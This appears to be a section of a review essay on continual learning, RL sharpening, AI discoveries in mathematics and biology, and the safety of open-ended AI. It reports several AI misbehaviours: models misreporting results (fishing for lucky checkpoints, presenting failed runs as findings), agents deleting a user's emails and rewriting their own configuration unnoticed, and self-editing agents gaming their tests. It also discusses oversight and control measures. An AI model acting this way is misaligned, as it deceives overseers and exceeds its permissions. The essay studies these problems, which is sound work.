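A second experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The network started with five classes and received five more at a time, while still training on the old ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images, because its earlier training helped. After 40 classes it fell behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

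In the third experiment, a standard algorithm trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk. With constant friction underfoot, the robot improved for about 3 million steps, and then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode. The task stayed the same throughout, but the data the robot learned from changed as its behaviour changed.

Dohare and colleagues found that many units in the failing networks had become inactive and that the weights had grown. In a common design, a unit outputs zero whenever its combined input is negative. If that happens for every example, small changes to its incoming weights don't affect the network's output, so training can't revive it. Larger weights make each update relatively smaller. An update of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%.

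Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a few operations to each ordinary training step:

1. Update every unit's utility, a running average of the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights. An output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contribute 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.
2. Find the least useful unit among those above a certain age.
3. At a very low rate, reset that unit by giving it random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero.

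In the CIFAR-100 experiment, this replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. This also gives the unit a utility of zero, so the age rule protects it from replacement until it has had time to become useful.

The method, with a slight penalty on large weights, removed the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100 and kept the robot improving for all 50 million steps. On ImageNet the penalty was enough by itself, and the network was still improving after 5,000 tasks. The penalty alone worked less well for the robot, because it kept the weights too small for the robot to commit to good behaviour. Dohare and colleagues say that continual backpropagation maintains plasticity "indefinitely", which a finite run can't show. Still, the result is strong evidence that the decline isn't inherent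 in neural networks. The method also resembles evolution on a small scale, with random variation and selection among units.

### Does the same happen to language models?

In 2024 a comparable study of large language models was too expensive. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained eight smaller models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting their vocabulary tables. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its predictions improved. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese stayed new to the original model.

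Practice in other languages at first made the larger models better at learning Vietnamese, but every model eventually got worse at it. The two smallest declined from the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters declined only after the seventh. The effects were small, since even the largest model gained only slightly more than 1.5% before its decline.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

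T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Ten times as many parameters postpone the decline by a factor of about 6.7. For a billion parameters, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This fits a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, in which models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens. For 7 billion parameters it gives about 9 trillion tokens, but such a model is 22 times larger than any used to fit the formula.

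Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, which means that sudden changes of language do not fully explain the loss.

It is less clear why this happens in language models than in the image networks. In a model with 53 million parameters, over 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But a 12-million-parameter model kept getting worse after its share of inactive units had stopped rising, and a 106-million-parameter model got worse while its average weight was shrinking. Resetting inactive units may therefore only partly solve the problem in language models.

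### New abilities or better odds?

A model can remain able to learn and still explore less and less. Researchers look for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The hypothetical model below attempts two problems before and after reinforcement learning.

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
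|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 2% | 11% | 93% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model about four times as likely to succeed on its first attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B. This can easily happen when training uses only eight attempts per problem. About 85% of the time, all eight attempts at B fail, leaving nothing to reinforce, while attempts at A keep succeeding.

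In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

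Lucky guesses might explain such a lead, so Yue and colleagues read the models' solutions to the hardest problems solved on another test. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, which researchers call sharpening. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could solve.

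Nvidia's ProRL project reported in the same year that much longer training does expand a model's abilities. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that ProRL's progress levelled off after about 3,000 steps and attributed this to too few attempts per problem. If a correct solution turns up in 1% of attempts, 16 attempts miss it 85% of the time, but 512 attempts miss it only 0.6% of the time. An update that rewards the solutions found can make the missed ones less likely.

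Raising the number of attempts from 16 to 512 lifted the stalled model's mathematics score from 61.7 to 63.0. With 16 attempts, further training raised the score to 62.1, but it then slipped to 62.0. The training settings therefore partly caused the plateau. However, a higher score doesn't show that the model can solve problems its base model never could.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number that it could solve before. Most of this loss came late in training. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

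Chen and colleagues then concentrated training on problems with few or no successes. Pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four of their tests, but the only large gain was from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, so the difference was three problems. Evidence for the opposing view, that training only sharpens, can be just as weak. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its finding "decisive", although pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 on 30 problems, a difference of one.

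Larger comparisons from October 2026 mostly support Yue and colleagues. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with their base models. Solving problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points to any test score. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and confirmed only 3.5% of these successes.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to agents that use tools over many steps. On a simulated shopping task, a 31-billion-parameter base model solved over 85% of the problems within 128 attempts, while its trained version solved 56%. Training raised the share of problems solved on every attempt from 0% to 26%, but it also raised the share never solved from 12.4% to 44%. The comparison slightly favours the base models because they had a more forgiving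 interface and the trained models ran without their usual extended reasoning.

Training can add abilities under some conditions. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models that already had the component skills learned to combine them in new ways. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a stricter requirement. Models that had seen two-part problems learned to solve longer ones, but models that knew only the separate parts did not improve. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models combined what they had learned about simulating moving objects, but their scores stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion.

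The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised pass@k at large k if the model had not already been trained on solutions to the same questions, and otherwise only sharpened the model. Current training therefore seems able to extend a model's range by recombining what it has learned, but rarely takes it much further. These experiments used open models with at most about 35 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading companies' training.

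### Entropy collapse

Exploration shrinks during training because a model samples its likeliest tokens most often, so those tokens are rewarded most often and become likelier still. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, while a choice between tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% has only 0.08 bits. When entropy falls close to zero, the model's repeated attempts at a problem become nearly identical. Researchers call this fall entropy collapse.

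This can happen quickly. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes runs in which entropy fell by 73% within 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training. By then, the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. The formula R = −a·eᴴ + b relates performance R to entropy H, with constants a and b for each run. Performance rises as the model's outputs become less varied, but entropy cannot fall below zero, so performance cannot exceed b − a.

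One remedy is to let each update raise the probability of unlikely tokens by more. Many algorithms cap the increase at about 20%. A token at 0.01 can then reach only 0.012, while one at 0.9 has no effective limit, because a 20% increase would take it to 1.08 and a probability cannot exceed 1. *DAPO* (2025) raises the cap to 28%. This change added 2 points to the score on a mathematics competition, and together with other changes it raised the score from 30 to 50.

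Two other methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, hold back updates to the few tokens that reduce entropy most. According to *Recipe*, part of the documentation for the verl training library, Clip-Cov raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.8 to 50.3, and KL-Cov raised it to 52.2. The higher limit alone raised it to 47.2.

But more entropy isn't always better. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy almost to zero early in training and still scored 71% on a mathematics test. A Clip-Cov run's score fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as its answers grew to the length limit. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) also found that training collapsed sooner when the researchers let entropy grow faster. A model that chooses its words at random has high entropy but explores nothing useful.

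Some newer remedies therefore adjust exploration to the situation. Oh and colleagues make sampling more random on hard problems and less random on easy ones, which improved both success on single attempts and coverage. After entropy collapses, *Long-MDR* (2026) returns to a version of the model saved before the collapse and only then adds pressure to explore. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) changes the training objective to reward success within k attempts.

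### The big world hypothesis

In 2024, Javed and Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, that the world is always bigger than the agent. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) explains that such an agent may be too small to learn the best fixed solution, so it should keep adjusting an approximate one rather than stop learning.

Suppose an agent can store only one number, which it uses to predict each day's temperature. Half the year is always 25 degrees and the other half always 5. The best fixed prediction is 15, which is wrong by 10 degrees every day. An agent that stores yesterday's temperature is wrong on only two days a year. The yearly pattern never changes, but the agent has to keep learning because it can't store the whole pattern. It also has to erase the summer temperature to store the winter one, so forgetting isn't always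 a failure.

The paper argues for the hypothesis on the grounds that an agent is part of its world, and the whole has more capacity than any of its parts. This is convincing for the physical world as a whole, but many tasks are much smaller. A program that plays perfect noughts and crosses, for example, has nothing more to learn about the game. Continual learning becomes necessary when a task has more useful detail than the agent can store, and an open-ended learner is likely to reach that point.

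### More parameters, longer reasoning or external memory

If the formula of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues holds, adding parameters delays the loss of plasticity, but with diminishing returns. It also lets a learner store more, and limited storage may be part of what held AdA back. Adding parameters doesn't prevent sharpening, though. In Oh and colleagues' shopping task, a base model with 31 billion parameters overtook its trained version after about three attempts, while one with 4 billion still hadn't after 128.

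A learner sometimes plateaus because of how it is trained, not because it has reached its limit. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) reports that an agent trained with standard settings stalled after fewer than 10 billion steps. With over a million copies of the environment running at once, the agent kept improving for up to a trillion steps.

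Longer reasoning helps a model use what it already knows. Yang selected problems on which training had helped under a limit of 4,000 tokens. Under that limit, the trained model scored 0.68 and its base model 0.44, but the base model scored 0.80 with a limit of 64,000. Much of the apparent gain from training therefore came from finishing within the limit. Reasoning can also lead to a discovery, but it leaves the parameters unchanged, so the discovery is lost unless the system saves it or trains on it.

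An external memory reduces forgetting because it can store new facts for a frozen model to use without overwriting older skills. But an agent still has to decide what to take in, keep and discard, as Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues point out in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024). If it saves 1,000 notes a day and can read 100 per task, after a year it has to pick those 100 from 365,000. A model with frozen parameters can get better at choosing only to the extent that its notes help it choose.

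## Do AI discoveries in mathematics and science show open-ended exploration?

Training may narrow what a language model tries, yet in 2026 such models solved several famous open problems. Nobody knew the answers beforehand, so the results were new. But a system that answers one hard question and then stops until someone gives it another is not exploring the way evolution or science does. We can judge how close a discovery comes to that kind of exploration by asking who chose the question, who produced the ideas, what checked the answer, and whether the system went on to build on its own result.

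### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, is an evolutionary algorithm in which language models make the changes. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a scoring function, which AlphaEvolve cannot modify. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks one or more programs from an archive and puts them into a prompt.
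2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The scoring function runs the new program and rates the result.
4. Programs that work and score well join the archive, where they can become parents.

The archive also has to preserve variety, or descendants of one early success would soon fill it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two ways to do this: using MAP-Elites and keeping several "islands", populations that evolve mostly apart.

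AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The school method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it at two levels handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. Google reported that, on a set of about 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

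People chose these problems and wrote the scoring functions, while the language models wrote the changes. Within a run, AlphaEvolve builds on its own results, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls cumulative innovation because a small improvement becomes the basis for a larger one. But the user decides what the next run will be about. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes users alternating between specifying an experiment and interpreting its results, because many details of what they want become clear only once the experiment is under way.

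Other developers soon copied the method. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Several successors from 2026 hand more of the loop to the model:

- **Vesper**, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), lets a coding agent consult the database of earlier programs. A fixed rule still picks the parent. A second agent rejects programs that exploit flaws in the scoring function.
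- **Meta-Harness** has no selection rule. A coding agent reads every earlier version with its scores and decides what to change, but it improves the software around a language model instead of solving a scientific problem.
- **AgentDiscover** periodically clears the agent's working memory. According to *AgentDiscover* (2026), this saves money and helps the agent find new ideas, which fits the Picbreeder experiments, where a longer memory often did harm.

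These changes loosen the search procedure. They don't give the system a way to decide which problem deserves a search.

### Four discoveries from 2026

The most famous results of 2026 came from language models that write proofs or search data directly, without a numerical score to climb.

| Discovery | Source of the question | Source of the ideas | Check | Next steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (May) | Erdős; OpenAI chose the problem set | model | outside mathematicians | mathematicians |
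| CRISPR-like system (September) | people's role disputed | people's role disputed | function unknown in October | unclear |
| 3SUM hypothesis (October) | standard open problem | model | two specialists | the same specialists |
| Local smoothing conjecture (October) | open problem from 1991 | model | Lean | groups led by outside experts |

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. A general-purpose model disproved the conjecture while OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom had put the problem on a list of especially hard ones a month earlier and did not expect AI to solve it so soon, The Decoder reported. People, not the model, then built on the disproof. Will Sawin,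 a Princeton mathematician interviewed by Gayoung Lee of Gizmodo, carried the result further.

Waves can focus very sharply for an instant. The local smoothing conjecture is, roughly, that these moments are so brief that the focusing is much milder on average over time. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension on October 18 and formalized the proof in Lean the next day. Mathematicians already knew that the conjecture implied two other central ones, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, so the proof settled those too.

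According to Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026), the proof relies on a new auxiliary equation. The equation is the best candidate in these cases for a new concept in Cao and Yang's sense, but we can't tell from one proof whether it makes other problems easier too.

Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from the stated definitions, but people still have to check that the definitions capture the intended problem. Popular AI's example is another result OpenAI published the same day, a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that solving certain logic puzzles with n yes-or-no variables always takes time that grows exponentially with n. The Lean version covers a slightly slower algorithm than the manuscript's, though either algorithm refutes the hypothesis.

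OpenAI calls its manuscripts a form of "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It asked outside experts to organize groups that would work out what the results mean. So people took on the job of turning the model's proof into something others could use.

The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could bring the exponent below 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted it by lowering the exponent to 1.9992. Ignoring constant factors, the new method halves the work only when the list has about 2^1,250 numbers, so it has no practical use. The refutation matters because theorists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. An internal Anthropic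 model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. An open-ended system would have set itself the further problem of finding how much lower the exponent can go.

### How much did people steer?

The hardest case to judge comes from biology. Anthropic said in September that about 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. There is no obvious equivalent of Lean, the proof-checking software, for checking the results of a database search, and as of early October nobody knew what the enzyme system does.

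Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's report, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), adds that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. Mestre thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that the company's biology team cannot see them.

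That reply addresses copying more than guidance. A complete record of the instructions would better show how much guidance the model had, because "look for unfamiliar enzymes near repeated DNA" reveals much of the answer, while "look for something interesting" reveals almost none. OpenAI published such instructions for its proof of a 50-year-old conjecture. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes them as mostly pushing the model to make a serious effort, for example by dividing the work among as many as 64 agents. Instructions of that kind don't supply the mathematics.

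A model can also take ideas from the literature without anyone noticing. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood warns that AI tends to present every idea as its own and that very similar ideas in earlier work had gone uncredited. Missing credit makes it harder to tell how far a model went beyond its sources, though it doesn't make a proof less correct, and human mathematicians borrow constantly too.

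### Whole research cycles

Some systems are meant to choose the research question as well as answer it. The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI and academic partners introduced in 2024, proposes an idea in machine learning, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes a paper. In 2025 the team submitted three papers by the system's second version to a conference workshop, and reviewers scored one high enough for acceptance. Workshops have lower standards than the main conference, and people had picked the three papers from a larger batch.

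*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a stricter test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to invent a better way to train language models after their initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique that people had published too recently for either model to have seen. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that technique's improvement. The figure fell to 15% after allowing for slower training and leaving out gains from repeated runs. Its method also seemed to copy earlier ones.

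Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, but it reported a gain after rerunning nearly identical experiments, in its own words "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A system that built on such results would fill its archive with chance results. Newer models that had probably seen the published technique during training still failed to match it, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem.

In November Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, grading them by the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious flaw in a system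 that must decide which results to build on.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round with earlier models in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong and colleagues also found that AI can suggest promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into workable experiments.

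### Do models know what is worth pursuing?

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this second difficulty on a larger scale. They gave six language models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and checked how well these covered the ideas in papers that people published in 2026. Even researchers in the same field mostly do different things, so they used how well those papers matched one another as the standard for comparison. The models reached about 18% of that level. With up to 17 times as many proposals, coverage levelled off well below it.

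Checking whether proposals match what people did next is an odd test of originality, because an excellent idea that nobody else had would score zero. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to rate proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. Proposals that matched no human paper received the lowest ratings, so most were probably weak ideas rather than neglected opportunities.

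The models also chose similar subjects when they had to pick their own. In the field of automated research, human papers had a diversity score of 87.5%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 12.9% when it knew only the field's name and definition, and 63.3% when each agent received a topic and could see earlier proposals. Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 38.6% to 67.2% under the same change. Much of the variety therefore came from the assigned topics. These models are small or old, and stronger ones may produce more varied proposals.

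Judging proposals is a separate skill from writing them. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them. They kept 92 pairs in which the researchers were confident that one proposal was better. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and a third, Astra, scored below it.

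With only 92 pairs, guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the rerun doesn't show that newer models have become better or worse judges. All the proposals came from one model, so they may also have been harder to tell apart than proposals from different people.

### Is the choice of problems the missing part?

There is a good case that AI discovery is already open-ended. Hughes and colleagues' test of novelty and learnability does not depend on who chose the questions. Mathematicians did not predict the unit distance disproof, and they learned enough from it to build on it. OpenAI followed it with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August and more results in October. Human mathematicians also spend much of their time on questions that others posed, and writing a long proof requires inventing many smaller questions.

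A year of results can establish only finite open-endedness, however, and it isn't obvious which system to attribute it to. OpenAI picked problems, changed its models and decided what to publish. The company, models and mathematicians together may be open-ended even if the models alone would stop when their list of problems ran out.

Others think AI still lacks the ability to choose its own questions. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that evaluation would have to move from solving problems to generating questions about which problems to solve. Bailey and colleagues' theorem-proving system suggests this too, since the exercises it made for itself stopped helping with the target problems once it could no longer see those problems. The crowding in *IdeaTaste* is further evidence for this view.

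But this second view needs refining, because both Epoch AI and Zhong and colleagues found that models are better at naming a promising direction than at turning it into a specific plan. They seem to lack the ability to find a question that is new, worth answering and precise enough to work on. Mathematicians had already done that work for the famous open problems. The evidence against the models also comes mainly from public ones, while the 3SUM proof and the unit distance disproof came from unreleased models, which may be better at choosing questions.

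An experiment could decide between the two views. Three copies of one system would work with equal computing power, the first on questions from mathematicians, the second on questions it chose itself, and the third on questions drawn at random from its own suggestions. Mathematicians would rate the theorems without knowing which copy had proved them. If the second copy did as well as the first, the system would not need people to choose its problems. If the second did no better than the third, the system could suggest questions but would choose among them no better than chance.

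Lean would also let researchers measure whether the system builds on its own work, because a formal proof records which earlier theorems it uses. They could count how many later theorems depend on the system's earlier ones and check whether these chains of dependence keep getting longer. They could then delete the earlier theorems from the memory of one copy of the system. If that copy made discoveries as quickly as an unaltered copy, the earlier theorems were not serving as stepping stones to new theorems.

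## Can an open-ended system be kept safe?

A system that chose its own questions and built on its own answers would be harder to supervise than one that stops after each task. Hughes and colleagues define an open-ended system as one whose outputs stay both novel and learnable for an observer, and part of the difficulty follows from this definition. For safety, the most important observers are the overseers who decide what the system may do next.

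### Why one test is not enough

If the overseers test a system thoroughly, approve it and never look at it again, their knowledge stays as it was on the day of the test. If the system is novel, for every output there will be a later one that they predict even less well. In the endless textbook, which adds one fact per chapter, overseers who stopped after chapter 3 lack 97 of the facts in chapter 100.

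Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this to safety certificates. They call an output A acceptable if Rₜ(A), the harm that overseers expect from it given what they know at time t, is no greater than a threshold ε. A certificate fails if one output is below the threshold and a later one is above it. The formula uses the overseers' own estimate, so it leaves out the more worrying case, in which they don't recognize the danger at all.

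Novelty doesn't imply harm. A system that produces new theorems forever may keep surprising its overseers without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their similar argument about alignment, the match between a system's behaviour and human values, needs more than novelty and learnability. But as a system keeps producing novelty, an old test gradually stops being evidence about its current behaviour.

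This already happens in systems that are far from fully open-ended. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared the safety of language models before and after they trained on data they had generated. Safety declined in every model, and it declined further with each round of training.

The learnability requirement is reassuring because overseers who keep studying a system's outputs get better at predicting later ones. But each new output still contains something that even overseers who have studied all the earlier ones can't know in advance. Continued study keeps these surprises small without eliminating them, so overseers also need time to react before an output has irreversible effects.

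### When outputs arrive faster than people can study them

If the system adds ten chapters a day to a textbook and its overseers read eight, they are 60 chapters behind after 30 days and 120 after 60. The textbook is still learnable for someone who can read ten chapters a day, but not for these overseers. Reading a sample of chapters helps little, because every chapter depends on all the earlier ones.

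Hughes and colleagues point out that a system people can no longer understand is, by definition, no longer open-ended for them, though it may keep running. They therefore treat human understanding as a minimum requirement, and suggest automating the explanation of a system's behaviour or building systems meant partly to teach their observers.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human overseers long before any single output is too hard for experts to understand. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They found that people working on leading open-source AI projects were producing more code but writing fewer review comments per line. This is only indirect evidence, since a reviewer can understand code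 without commenting on it. They also cite experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well. Overseers who depend on AI summaries might likewise learn less from each output.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, and the people responsible for it have to explain it without help from AI, much as students defend a thesis. They must know its design and behaviour thoroughly, but needn't explain more about a model's internal workings than the field understands. If they fail, work on that piece stops until they can explain it. Repeated failures suspend the team's permission to release anything.

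Sampling can reveal a widespread problem. If nobody understands 10% of a company's projects, 20 random audits have an 88% chance of including at least one of them. But if nobody understands one project in 1,000, the chance is only 2%. Audits test whether people understand their work, and although they need that understanding to judge whether the work is safe, it doesn't make the work safe.

### Control and creativity

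An open-ended search is also hard to steer, because its designers affect the results only indirectly. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish between the explicit incentives that drive the search, the incentives of the agents it produces, and the designer's ideal objective, which includes not causing harm. In ordinary machine learning, designers try to translate the ideal objective directly into explicit incentives, but in an open-ended search the explicit incentives, such as a reward for new behaviour, are often a guess about what will lead to creativity.

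In their main example, Ecoffet and colleagues imagine that evolution was meant to produce beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection with intelligence. Yet it produced people, whose desires differ from that incentive, as birth control shows. They argue that much of what is valuable in human life, including justice and creativity, depends on this difference. Much safety research tries to keep an AI's goals close to those its designers chose, but in an open-ended system it may be desirable for agents to depart from the incentives that produced them.

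People judge the outcome of evolution by values that evolution helped give them, so their approval is weak evidence that another search would produce agents that are good for people.

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the conflict between control and creativity by imagining two societies that want the same new technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that could be used as weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and whom they tell, which is safer but probably much slower. The best arrangement between the two is unclear.

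Past attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders made foxes tame in 30 generations. Cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage and didn't control the pests they were meant to eat. One likely reason for the difference is that the breeders could inspect each generation before choosing the parents of the next, while nobody could remove the toads once they had been released.

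Ecoffet and colleagues suggest testing control in harmless systems first. Researchers could run a search for a while, make several copies, and let each continue with different random numbers. If the copies end up in similar places, the search is more predictable than it seems. Another test would use MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution of each kind. The search would have to find good solutions of the wanted kinds without ever finding good ones of the forbidden kinds. Ecoffet and colleagues offer "few confident recommendations" in their 2020 paper because there was little evidence to base them on.

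### Should safety come before deployment?

Sheth and colleagues argue that developers must deal with the risks of open-ended AI before they deploy it widely. Most of the seven risks they list also apply in some form to other capable AI systems.

| Risk | In any capable AI | What open-endedness adds |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | errors in unfamiliar situations | outputs that keep getting harder to predict |
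| Weak control | vague or forgotten instructions | guidance that goes out of date |
| Misalignment | training that rewards the wrong thing | no fixed objective to check, and goals that may change after approval |
| Poor traceability | networks that are hard to interpret | long histories that nobody can easily repeat |
| Wasted resources | expensive training | no way to know when a useful result will come |
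| Social harm | misleading outputs, unclear responsibility | change that outpaces institutions |
| Trade-offs | pressure to release quickly | novelty that competes with safety |

Their examples illustrate both columns. An agent built with OpenClaw, a popular agent program, began deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first. Any agent that works for a long time with limited memory could do this, whether or not it produces anything new. In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly task that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. This case is closer to the problem of goals that change after approval.

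Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Their evidence is that OpenClaw's collection of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. Safety fell behind in this case, but that doesn't prove it always must, because better checking tools could make a system safer without slowing it down. The claim is more convincing if the overseers' capacity stays the same.

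They propose four kinds of measure:

- **Oversight.** Cheap automatic monitors would check everything and pass doubtful cases to stronger models or people. The monitors would have to keep learning too.
- **Constraints.** The system would explore only near behaviour already known to be safe, or would have a limit on how much each output may differ from the last.
- **Adaptive alignment.** Developers would keep updating the values and feedback that guide the system, instead of training these in once.
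- **Continuous evaluation.** Tests would change along with the system, and testers would attack the whole process rather than a single version of it.

Safety and novelty are hard to combine. If the system must stay close to a fixed set of approved behaviours, it will eventually run out of substantially new ones. But if it only has to stay close to its previous output, many small changes can take it far from anything people approved. To get both, overseers would have to extend the approved set as they learn, so the system could explore only as fast as they could study its new behaviours.

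Some people object that such limits would be ineffective or would delay valuable discoveries. Sheth and colleagues reply that they don't want to restrict open-ended research in general, and they accept freer exploration in art and games than in medicine or robotics.

### Using open-ended search for safety

Hughes and colleagues accept that open-ended AI brings new dangers, but argue that people will need open-ended discovery to manage the risks of superhuman AI. They compare this to the way societies have developed norms and institutions to govern increasingly capable people. If nobody can foresee every problem, a fixed set of safeguards will eventually be inadequate, and something has to keep inventing new ones. They want the search to favour knowledge that people can understand and use, and they want each failure to lead to stronger safeguards.

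In a small experiment in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), researchers asked their self-editing coding agents to fix a fault in which a language model reports using a tool that it never used. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 out of 2 by partly fixing the fault. Another scored a perfect 2 without fixing it, because its changes defeated the test. Such gaming was more common when the agents could see the code that checked them. The search found a useful safeguard, but people had to examine the top-scoring agent to discover that it hadn't fixed the fault.

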